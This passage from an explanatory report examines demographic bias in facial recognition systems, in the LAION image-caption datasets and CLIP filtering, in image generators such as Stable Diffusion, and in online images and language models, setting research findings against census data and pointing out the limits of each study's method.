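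At a threshold of 0.85, the program still found 97.4% of people, and the gaps in false matches between groups were too small to be statistically significant. The Home Office wrote that the program found over 99% of people at the setting police used, which corresponds to roughly 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's figures. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police briefly moved to a stricter setting but went back after forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, a stricter threshold missed only slightly more people, but real pictures from security cameras are worse and score lower, so the matches police lost probably included some correct ones as well as some strangers.

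A false match in these searches harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The laboratory therefore estimated which groups the false top matches would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the false top matches, against 1% of arrests. Asian men would make up 27%, against 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, against 69% of arrests. These figures assume a database split equally between groups. The real database is not split equally, and a group with fewer pictures in it has fewer chances of a false match. But the real database is also about a hundred times as large, so the same threshold would let through more false matches overall.

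The Home Office had already chosen a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same people and pictures, and found a range of thresholds at which the new program made no mistakes of either kind for any group. Gaps appeared only outside that range. At a much stricter threshold, the program found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women, and at a much looser one, people in their twenties had more false matches than people over 41. This is a big improvement, but the test pictures were mostly sharp and frontal, and blurred footage could push scores out of the error-free range.

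### What followed in 2026

Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions of its software had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The police were using version 5.5, while the current version was 5.9. The ICO, Britain's data regulator, had learned of the problem only a week before it responded, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

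The Home Office planned to try out the Idemia program in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It had argued that trained staff check every match, so the bias need not affect an investigation. The inspectors' report, published in November 2026, weakens that argument. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, and that some acted without enough checking. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

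A week earlier, the government had promised new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Is unbalanced data the cause?

The usual explanation for these gaps is that developers trained the programs on too few women and too few people with dark skin. This is a reasonable guess, and some evidence supports it for false matches. A network learns to tell apart the faces it trains on. If it trains on few West African faces, it may not learn the features that distinguish them, and may give two strangers a high similarity score. In 2019 NIST found that most algorithms produced more false matches on East Asian faces, but several algorithms from China did not. Chinese developers presumably train on more Chinese faces, although NIST did not have their training data to confirm this.

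The British tests partly support this. The Cognitec and Idemia programs processed the same faces from the same cameras and compared them with essentially the same gallery, but only Cognitec's had a large ethnic gap in false matches. The faces and photographs therefore do not make such a gap inevitable. But Idemia may have had better data, more data or a newer method, and the tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

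Researchers can test whether an imbalance in training data causes a gap in accuracy by training the same network on different mixes of faces. In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer trained 42 networks on seven ratios of men to women. Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, which suggests that underrepresentation alone does not explain it.

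In *Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mei Wang and Weihong Deng trained a standard network on equal numbers of people from four racial groups. The network still made mistakes on about 6% of pairs of African faces and 4% of pairs of white faces. Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues found in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) that a network trained only on African faces was less biased than one trained on a balanced set.

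Training data still matters, since changing the mix changed the bias in the last experiment. But these experiments show that equal numbers from each group are the wrong goal, much as adding women's files did not help the hiring model whose ratings were biased. The academic training sets also consist largely of scraped celebrity pictures, so a "balanced" set may have as many women as men but show less variety within one group.

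False non-matches also have other causes, for which the evidence is stronger. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-exposure of dark skin, over-exposure of fair skin, and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people. More training data cannot restore detail that a camera failed to record. Cynthia Cook and colleagues (2019) photographed 363 volunteers with eleven commercial camera systems and found that darker skin was associated with lower similarity scores, but that the size of the effect depended on the camera. Sirotin (2021), one of Cook's co-authors, describes this as an interaction between the face and the sensor.

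Hair also affects accuracy. In *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020), Albiero and Bowyer noted that women's hairstyles cover more of the face. When they compared pictures with the same amount of visible face, women no longer had the higher false non-match rate. Young people's faces change quickly. Grother reports that one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the picture on file was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

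NIST finds that false match rates differ between groups even among high-quality portraits, so lighting cannot explain most false matches. It attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy, and the gaps between groups to similarity scores that run higher for one group than for another, which under-representation in the training data can cause. If the same threshold applies to everyone, the group with higher scores gets more false matches. An operator could set a separate threshold for each group, but the software would first have to classify each stranger by group, and would sometimes be wrong.

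Skewed training data is a likely but unproven cause of false matches, and balancing the groups in the data does not reliably fix the problem. Better cameras may do more than a new dataset to reduce false non-matches for a police force or an airport.

### A dataset that asked first

Scraping more faces to fill the gaps intrudes on the privacy of the people in the pictures. After Gender Shades, IBM released nearly a million photos of faces from the photo site Flickr to help make face recognition fairer, but it had not asked the people shown.

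Sony AI, a research company within Sony, took the opposite approach with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE. Alice Xiang, Jerone Andrews and colleagues describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). It holds 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Every participant agreed to the use of their pictures, received at least the local minimum wage and can withdraw. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face, as the crowdworkers did for ImageNet. The dataset also records the lighting, camera, hairstyle and skin colour.

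Some face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. The extra records let the researchers trace this partly to greater variety in hairstyles, which fits Albiero and Bowyer's result. The researchers also tested models that answer questions about pictures. When asked a neutral question about a person's occupation, the models sometimes included "thief" or "drug dealer" in their answers, more often for some ancestry and pronoun groups than for others. When asked what crime the person had committed, they gave toxic answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry.

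FHIBE is smaller than Labeled Faces in the Wild, and far smaller than the set of 4.4 million pictures on which Facebook trained DeepFace. Its terms allow it to be used only for measuring and reducing bias. Even for that, it has too few people from some countries. The average is about 24 per country, which is not enough to measure a separate error rate for Ghana or Vietnam. Recruiting, paying and checking people one at a time costs far more per picture than scraping does. A company can afford that for a test set of ten thousand pictures, but a training set would cost hundreds or thousands of times as much.

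## LAION, pictures and captions scraped from the web

LAION, a non-profit research group, released LAION-5B in 2022, a year after the smaller LAION-400M. The dataset contains links to 5.85 billion pictures. Unlike Sony AI, LAION did not ask the people in its pictures for consent. Volunteers ran some of the processing on their own computers.

LAION wanted an open alternative to private data. In 2021 OpenAI had released CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, but not the 400 million picture-text pairs used to train it. Because LAION's datasets are public, outsiders can examine them and compare them with the models trained on them.

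### From a web archive to a dataset

In *LAION-400M* (2021), Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues started from Common Crawl's archive of web pages. Their software downloaded every picture that had alt text. It dropped picture-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or a picture smaller than 5 kilobytes, and removed duplicates. CLIP then scored how well each picture matched its alt text, and the software discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold the team chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

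CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together so that a picture's list would be similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows. It reaches 1 when the arrows point the same way, but even accurate captions often score only about 0.3.

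Some filter was necessary because much alt text is useless as a caption. Website owners often write it to attract search engines. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, about 11% of the pictures with alt text had descriptions such as "blank", according to figures cited by Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the threshold for the larger dataset to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. The CLIP filter still removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pictures. Of the remaining pairs, 2.32 billion have English captions (the subset LAION-2B) and 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages. The rest have captions too short for their language to be identified, such as product names.

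The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B and then on smaller subsets of LAION-5B. About two thirds of its training steps used "aesthetic" pictures, selected with a model built on CLIP, which had already been used to filter LAION.

LAION's researchers recommended the dataset only for academic research and advised against using it in products without careful checks. Hong and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion nevertheless gained tens of millions of users. In December 2023, after a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, LAION withdrew the dataset. It released a cleaned version in 2024.

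### A filter with its own bias

If CLIP has learned a stereotype from OpenAI's data, it will give higher scores to captions that fit the stereotype, and more of those captions will end up in LAION. A new model trained on LAION then learns from pairs that CLIP scored highly. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset takes on CLIP's biases, and that nobody outside OpenAI can properly assess them while CLIP's training data remains private.

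Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, gave CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. The caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that called her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31, so only the sexist caption would have got into LAION-400M. Gender bias may not be the whole explanation, since the second caption also mentions her smile and orange suit, which CLIP can detect. In a similar test with Barack Obama's official portrait, a caption falsely calling him an illegal president passed the threshold and an accurate one failed. These hand-picked examples show that the filter can accept a worse caption and reject a better one, but not how often this happens.

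To measure the filter's effect, researchers need the rejected pairs as well as the accepted ones. Hong and colleagues therefore used CommonPool, a collection of scraped pictures and alt text not yet filtered with CLIP. They scored 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%, a cut-off similar to LAION's. They also ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample and looked at about 11,000 pictures with a single face. The software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more after, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%.

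CLIP also strongly favoured English, the language of its own training data. English captions made up 36% of a sample before filtering and more than half afterwards, with 48% of them passing the filter. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those that mentioned other groups. The words "technology" and "career" helped a caption pass more if it also mentioned a man, while "queen" and "valentines" helped more if it mentioned a woman.

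The filter passed pictures that the researchers classed as Black more often than those they classed as white, and pictures classed as Asian least often, so it did not work against every minority. A lower pass rate also does not prove that CLIP responds to the group itself. For example, pictures of men may come more often from websites that write good captions. The filtered data contains a smaller share of women in either case, but improving CLIP would help less if the websites are the cause.

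### Who is in LAION-400M

*Multimodal datasets*, the first audit of LAION-400M, relied on the dataset's search page. It reports that harmless queries such as "Latina", "aunty" and "nun" returned pornography. To rule out a fault in the search tool, the researchers also checked the captions directly. Of 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28% had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or the link. This test was crude, and if it matched parts of words, it would also have counted every link containing "photo" or "hotel".

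For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the whole dataset. They had downloaded it in September 2022, when about 91% of the links still worked. A detection program drew 277 million boxes, one around each person it found. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer matched human judgement reliably at that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures.

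There were too many people to label by hand, so Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier. They first used three AI models that can describe pictures to label 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They then took 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of them ones on which the three models agreed, and used most of them to train a smaller, faster model. It gave the same answer as the three models on 97% of the boxes held back for testing, but that figure overstates its accuracy because these were mostly easy cases. On two other datasets with human labels, it was right 95% and 90% of the time.

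They labelled perceived race or ethnicity in a similar way, with seven categories and an "unclear" option. To find training examples, they searched for captions containing words linked to each category, such as country names, and again kept the pictures on which all three models agreed. This classifier matched the models' labels 87% of the time.

Men appeared in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. The rest were mixed or unclear. Of the boxes labelled either male or female, about 55% showed men, a moderate imbalance compared with the 77.5% in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The classifier marked race or ethnicity as unclear in more than half of the boxes. It labelled about 28% of all boxes white, roughly four times the share it labelled Black, the next largest group.

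Stereotypical associations were much stronger than the overall imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, left out those with mixed or unclear groups, and compared each group's share of the remaining pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share in pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
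| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so a group that makes up 2% of the dataset and 6% of the pictures with crime words has an increase of 200%. The Middle Eastern figure is so high partly because the group is small, although tripling is still a large increase.

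A picture with a crime word in its caption may show a victim, a lawyer, or an actor in a police drama rather than a criminal, and Girrbach and colleagues did not separate these cases. Men also commit most violent crimes, so some of their excess would appear even in an accurate collection of news photographs. A model trained on the pairs still learns to associate the words with the faces. The Middle Eastern figure needs extra caution because the classifier learned that category partly from captions naming Middle Eastern countries. It may have learned to recognise headscarves or war zones as well as faces, and pictures of war zones are likely to have violent captions.

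The tone of the captions also differed between groups. Of the captions that were not neutral, a word-counting program rated 33% as negative for pictures of men, 21% for women and 40% for people labelled Middle Eastern. The researchers found that the topics most strongly tied to Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military, while those for white women included pregnancy, flowers and beauty pageants.

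### Two classifiers and 79,902 faces

LAION-5B is too large for most teams to label in full. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues randomly sampled about a million links from the cleaned 2024 version, half from LAION-2B and half from the multilingual part. Only 46% of the links still led to the right picture. In those pictures, a detector found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels. The researchers then ran two existing classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on every face and compared the results.

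| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 57–61% | over 70% |
| Largest age group | 20–29 | 30–39 |
| Largest racial group | White | White |
| Middle Eastern and Asian faces | More Middle Eastern, fewer Asian | Fewer Middle Eastern, more Asian |
| Black women | Slightly over-represented | Under-represented |

FairFace and DeepFace both labeled 50–60% of the faces as white. In both sets of labels, women were over-represented among younger people and men among older people, with the change at age 30 in FairFace's labels and 40 in DeepFace's. This difference fits DeepFace's general tendency to estimate higher ages. A third program, which labels facial expressions, detected anger more often in men's faces and happiness more often in women's.

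Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which covers only random sampling error. The gap of ten points or more between the two classifiers is a far larger source of uncertainty, and a bigger sample would not reduce it. A classifier that mistakes women for men more often than the reverse will inflate the men's share at any sample size. Dead links add further uncertainty, since pictures that vanish from the web may differ from those that stay.

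LAION-5B shows more men than women, mostly young adults, and more white people than any other group. These findings are fairly reliable because the classifiers agree on them. The classifiers disagree on other findings, such as those for Black women, so the study can't establish even the direction of the bias there. FairFace classifies about 94% of white faces correctly but only 75% of others, so the figures for small groups are the least reliable. The multilingual half had slightly more racial variety than the English half, but also a larger excess of men.

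### Testing whether models inherit the skew

Most earlier studies had compared models with workforce statistics. Girrbach and colleagues had labels for all of LAION-400M, so they could compare models with their training data, category by category.

1. They listed words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". Most came from a list that Guilbeault and colleagues had used to study image search, and 2,261 of those appeared often enough in LAION-400M.
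2. For each word, they found the captions that contained it and kept the pictures that showed only women or only men. The share with women measured the skew in the data. If 300 of 1,000 such pictures for "sailor" show women, the share is 30%.
3. For CLIP, they compared each word with a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men, and calculated how much better the word matched one set than the other. They divided the difference by the typical spread of the scores. A positive result means that CLIP associates the word with women.
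4. For Stable Diffusion, they asked for "a picture of a sailor", and so on, until they had 100 pictures of a single person with a clear gender, or had made 500 attempts. The measure was the share of women in the pictures they kept.
5. They plotted every word as a point, with the data's skew on one axis and the model's on the other, and fitted a straight line.

R² is the share of the variation in the model's skew that the line accounts for. If all the points fell on the line, R² would be 1 and the skew in the data would perfectly predict the skew in the model. For Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 in version 1.1 and 0.63 in version 1.4. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, it was 0.71 when the test pictures also came from LAION, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the data accounts for 60–70% of the models' gender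 bias.

That is a strong relationship for such a simple measure. A high R² means that CLIP leans male for roughly the same words as the pictures do, but it doesn't show how far CLIP leans. The model could be copying the bias in its data, exaggerating it or toning it down. For example, if a generator doubled every deviation from an even split, turning 40% women into 30% and 45% into 40%, all the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1.

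The test also doesn't show that 60–70% of the bias would disappear if LAION were balanced. Nobody changed the data and retrained the models, so other causes could contribute to the pattern. Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a part of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on OpenAI's private data. If that data has the same stereotypes as LAION, some of the skew may come from there. The labels describe LAION-400M, but the two Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the comparison assumes that the two datasets are alike.

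The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures of people who were not white had captions containing the words on the list. This shortage resulted from the under-representation that the same researchers had measured, so the strongest evidence linking LAION to the models trained on it concerns only men and women.

The remaining 30–40% may come from less direct associations. For example, if LAION rarely shows women near machines, a model could link "pilot" with men even if LAION's pictures of pilots were evenly split. The remainder may also come from the training process or from errors in the labels.

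### Are larger datasets worse?

Developers want larger datasets because they improve accuracy. Schuhmann and colleagues trained two CLIP-style models for the same number of steps, one on LAION-2B and one on LAION-400M. The first correctly classified 75.4% of ImageNet's test pictures, and the second 73.9%. Some developers also hoped that good captions would outweigh bad ones in a large enough dataset.

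Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether hateful captions were more common in LAION-2B than in the smaller LAION-400M. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B, then ran a hate-speech detector on them. They counted a caption if the detector scored it above 0.5 for being hateful, aimed at a particular group, or aggressive. The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B.

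With samples this large, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Birhane and colleagues report an increase of about 12%, a cautious figure based on the nearest ends of the two margins of error. The rates themselves differ by 15%. LAION-2B is also more than five times as large, so the total number of such captions grew from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

The cause is less clear. LAION lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two releases, so the larger dataset also had a looser filter. Birhane and colleagues mention this and suggest that LAION may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. They showed that the larger dataset was worse, but didn't establish that size was the cause. Since LAION publishes the CLIP score of every pair, a researcher could apply the old threshold to LAION-2B and see whether the difference disappears.

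The audit also relied on a single detector, which may have flagged some text that wasn't hate speech. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a political headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Some readers would call that headline hateful and others merely slanted. If the detector's errors affected both datasets equally, their ranking would still be correct, but the measured rates could be far off.

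Girrbach and colleagues summarise two later studies that compared models trained on the two datasets. Birhane and colleagues (2024) found that more data can make a model more likely to label Black and Latino men as "criminal", and Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) found stronger gender and racial skew in CLIP models trained on the larger dataset. These results are consistent with the hate-speech audit, but they do not resolve the problem with the threshold, because the models were trained on the same two datasets.

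Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, avoided that problem by varying the number of examples from a single collection, Google's WebLI. Training on more examples did not reduce the models' general preference for "man" over "woman", and it strengthened the association between gender and occupation, probably because a model that trains for longer reproduces the patterns in its data more closely. Adding more of the same data therefore does not remove stereotypes and may strengthen them. Whether a larger dataset is worse in other ways depends on what its makers add and how they filter it.

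### Do image generators exaggerate the data?

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) questions whether Stable Diffusion is a clear case of bias amplification by examining what researchers had been comparing.

They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures of each with four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They also took 500 pictures per occupation from LAION whose captions contained the occupation's name. To measure amplification, they calculated how far each set was from an even split between women and men, then subtracted the LAION pictures' distance from the generated pictures' distance. In their example, 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women, which is 25 points from an even split. If 10% of the generated engineers are women, which is 40 points away, the amplification is 15 points.

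By this method, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew by 12.6 points on average. But unlike the prompts, about 60% of the captions in LAION revealed the person's gender, and they did so more often when it was unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The model learns what a female mechanic looks like from pictures captioned "female mechanic". A prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and those mostly belong to pictures of men.

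Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer in stages.

| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions with the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is because it includes captions that state a gender. When the caption says "female mechanic", the generator only has to follow the caption, and it produced the stated gender 98% of the time. The amplification for captions without gender words is more informative. It was 2.05 points, still only about a sixth of the original estimate.

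Some amplification remained even with both restrictions. It was 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of", and Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the difference. The wording can even reverse the skew. The generator mostly drew men when prompted for a portrait photo of an attorney, but mostly women when prompted for an attorney at work. A measurement based on a single prompt therefore partly reflects that prompt's wording.

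The method is somewhat circular, since the researchers used CLIP to label gender in both sets of pictures, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode its prompts. They also left out occupations whose gender skew changed direction between the data and the output.

The result changes the explanation, but people who type "engineer" without specifying a gender still get fewer women than LAION's pictures of engineers contain. The model seems to have learned this largely from how people write captions, so the researchers suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts. Their explanation doesn't extend to the cooking photographs that Zhao and colleagues studied, because that system worked from pictures and had no prompts that could differ from captions.

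### Rebalancing CLIP's data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the data and retrained the models, as other researchers had done for face recognition. They trained more than 150 CLIP-style models, most on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI.

Their algorithm assigns each pair a probability of staying in the dataset and adjusts these probabilities until men and women appear in the chosen proportions and neither gender is associated with any of the listed occupations. If most of the nurses are women, for example, it can drop some pictures of female nurses and keep more of the pictures of male nurses. The procedure removed only about 10% of the data, much less than the ImageNet team's rebalancing would have removed from many of its categories.

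The researchers tested the models for two kinds of bias. They checked whether the models preferred the label "man" or "woman" for ImageNet pictures, few of which contain people. A model with no default gender should have no preference. They also checked whether the models linked occupations more closely with pictures of men or of women. Balancing the data reduced both biases, which is direct evidence that the data caused part of them.

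Training on balanced data for the last 10% of the time had a large effect on the default gender. The links between gender and occupation changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A developer can therefore correct the default gender with a short period of training at the end, but has to plan ahead to weaken occupational stereotypes.

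Indirect associations were harder to remove. The researchers also tried to separate gender from related things such as computers and briefcases, in case a model was learning stereotypes through them. This further reduced the preference for one gender in unrelated pictures, but it made the occupational stereotypes worse than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

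Balancing also made the models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. The algorithm had removed mainly pictures of people, which matter much more for describing a street scene than for recognising a car. When the researchers used a newer type of model and first discarded pairs with poorly matching captions, balancing slightly improved the scores on both kinds of task. Discarding those pairs is the same kind of filtering that shifted CommonPool towards men, so it makes sense to filter first and balance afterwards.

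Even in this best case, much of the bias remained. The researchers showed the newer model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. On one set of test faces, the model trained on ordinary data chose one gender about 69% of the time for the most skewed occupation, compared with 65% after balancing. On the other two sets of pictures, balancing reduced the largest gap between the genders by about 12% and 28%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balanced data helps but is not enough, and recommend combining it with corrections during and after training. They tested only perceived gender and only models that match pictures with text, so the effect could be different for race or for image generators.

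## How women and men appear online and in what language models write

A model can copy its training data perfectly and still misrepresent the world if the data does. The audits of LAION showed who appears in scraped pictures and how closely models repeat the pattern, but did not compare those pictures with real women and men. Two studies in *Nature* test whether online sources represent society accurately, one for gender alone and one for gender and age together.

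### Pictures are more skewed than text

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues examined nearly 3,500 "social categories", words for kinds of people such as "doctor", "neighbour" and "friend". They collected over a million pictures from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. About 62% of the categories leaned male in the pictures, compared with 56% in text from Google News, according to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*. Guilbeault told The Fuller Project that men made up about 64% of the people in the Google pictures, 60% on IMDb and over 70% on Wikipedia.

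Part of the difference comes from the medium, since a writer can mention a nurse or a soldier without revealing the person's gender, which a photographer can rarely do. Reese (2024) reports in *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes* that every picture of a software developer showed a man, while the text also mentioned women. Compared with workforce figures, the pictures over-represented men across occupations, and the text was more likely to over-represent women. An image generator and a chatbot may therefore learn different gender biases about the same occupation.

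The researchers also asked volunteers to look up occupations in either Google Images or Google News. Those who used Google Images linked the occupations more strongly with one gender or the other, and some of the effect remained three days later.

### Younger women and older men

Age is a good test of distortion because governments record people's true ages. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) measured the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos.

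The researchers took 3,495 social categories from WordNet, the database that was also the source of ImageNet's labels. In August 2020 they searched Google Images for each category from servers in New York, using new accounts with no search history, and kept the top 100 pictures. They then repeated the searches with "female" or "male" added. Software cropped the faces, and 6,392 crowdworkers labelled them, with three workers for each face. The workers chose from seven age groups: 0–11, 12–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–54, 55–74 and 75 or over. The researchers also added pictures from Wikipedia and several existing datasets, some of which had their own age labels.

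| Source | How much younger women were | Source of the ages |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images, plain searches | 0.37 age groups | Crowdworkers |
| Google Images, with "female" or "male" | 0.29 age groups | Crowdworkers |
| Wikipedia, social categories | 0.71 age groups | Crowdworkers |
| IMDb, celebrities | 6.5 years | Dates of birth |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | 3.3 years | Dates of birth |
| Google Images, celebrities | 5.4 years | Dates of birth |
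| UTK, faces from across the web | 5.1 years | Software |
| Adience, faces from Flickr | 0.18 age groups (different scale) | Software |

The crowdworkers' age groups differ in width, so 0.37 groups can't be converted exactly to years. For people in their twenties to forties, it is roughly three to six years. Women also looked younger than men in Labeled Faces in the Wild, the collection of news photographs. In a set of celebrity videos from YouTube, 33% of the women were labeled "young", compared with 20% of the men.

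The celebrity figures are based on dates of birth, so make-up and photo filters can't explain them. On IMDb, the most common age was in the twenties for women and about 40 for men. But the figures may accurately reflect a film industry that prefers young actresses. The Google searches are more relevant for doctors and bankers, but crowdworkers guessed the ages in those images. The researchers tested the crowdworkers on faces of known age and found that they did not misjudge one gender more than the other.

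Language models link gender and age too. The researchers tested GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, which represents text as a long list of numbers. They wrote 50 pairs of sentences such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy" to mark the ends of a gender scale. They made an age scale the same way and placed every social category on both. The correlation between the scales was 0.87, where 1 would mean they line up perfectly. Categories closer to "male" were nearly always closer to "old". Eight other language models gave similar results. Like R² in the LAION study, the correlation does not measure how large the gap is.

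### What the census comparison can show

In the United States, occupations with a larger share of women do not tend to have younger workers. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between the share of women and workers' median age was −0.05, and there has been no clear link in any year since 2011.

Guilbeault and colleagues needed separate ages for women and men to compare this with the pictures. The US government publishes these for only five broad industries: management; sales; services; production and transport; and natural resources and construction. They matched 867 of their categories to census occupations and averaged the pictures within each industry.

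In census data for every year from 2019 to 2023, women working in sales, services and production were older than their male colleagues, but in Google's pictures of those industries the men were older. In sales, management and natural resources, the age gap was also larger in the pictures than in the census data for any of those years.

Five averages are thin evidence, however, and they combine very different jobs. The census average counts every worker, so common jobs dominate it. The researchers' average for the pictures gives every occupation equal weight. That alone could reverse a gap, as an invented industry shows. Suppose it has 900 cashiers and 100 brokers, with equal numbers of women and men in each job:

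| | Average age of women | Average age of men |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cashiers | 50 | 45 |
| 100 brokers | 35 | 45 |
| All workers, as in a census | 48.5 | 45 |
| Average of the two occupations | 42.5 | 45 |

Women can be older than men in the census but younger when ages are averaged across occupations, even if every picture shows the right age. Ruling this out for the real industries would require the ages of women and men in each occupation. An occupation's median age has no link to its share of women, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

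The researchers also found that men looked older than women more often in occupations with higher status and pay, but these links are very weak. The correlation was 0.08 for status as rated by the public and 0.11 for earnings, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation or less. With thousands of data points, even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant.

### Are stereotypes mostly accurate?

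Some psychologists, including Lee Jussim, argue that common stereotypes are largely accurate. They reason that a belief about a group would not spread so widely unless it matched what people see. Their opponents argue that stereotypes exaggerate small differences or describe differences that do not exist. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers often have nothing reliable to compare a stereotype with. Many stereotypes also include a judgement, such as that one group is better than another, which a census cannot confirm or refute.

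If the accuracy view is right, much of what this report calls stereotypical association is knowledge about the world, and removing it would make a model less accurate. The *Nature* studies give that view some support. Most American doctors are men, so search results that show mostly male doctors exaggerate a real difference, as Reese points out. In the 2025 study, people's guesses about the average age in an occupation rose and fell with the census figures, and GPT-2's associations partly predicted the real ages of women and men at work. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite research showing that gender stereotypes in text have weakened over the past century, and that employers in some fields now prefer women.

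Their strongest evidence against the accuracy view comes from the beliefs of people who had not looked at any pictures of workers. Among them, those who thought an occupation was mostly female guessed an average age 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. Census data do not justify this difference. These beliefs are a better test than the search results because Jussim's claim is about what people believe, and a search engine can return unrealistic pictures without anyone believing they are accurate.

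The census comparison therefore counts against one stereotype, that women at work are younger than men. It can't show whether stereotypes in general are accurate, or how many nurses are women. An accurate average is also little use for judging one person. Even if female accountants were younger on average, an employer would learn an applicant's age more reliably from her application.

### Searching for pictures of occupations

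The 2.15-year gap comes from an experiment on whether Google's pictures change what people believe. The researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of 500 Americans in November 2023, and 459 finished. Each participant was given 22 occupations drawn at random from a list of 54. One group searched Google Images for each occupation, uploaded a picture, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same age estimates.

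Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded one of a man. Compared with the control group, participants guessed 1.75 years lower after uploading a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after uploading one of a man.

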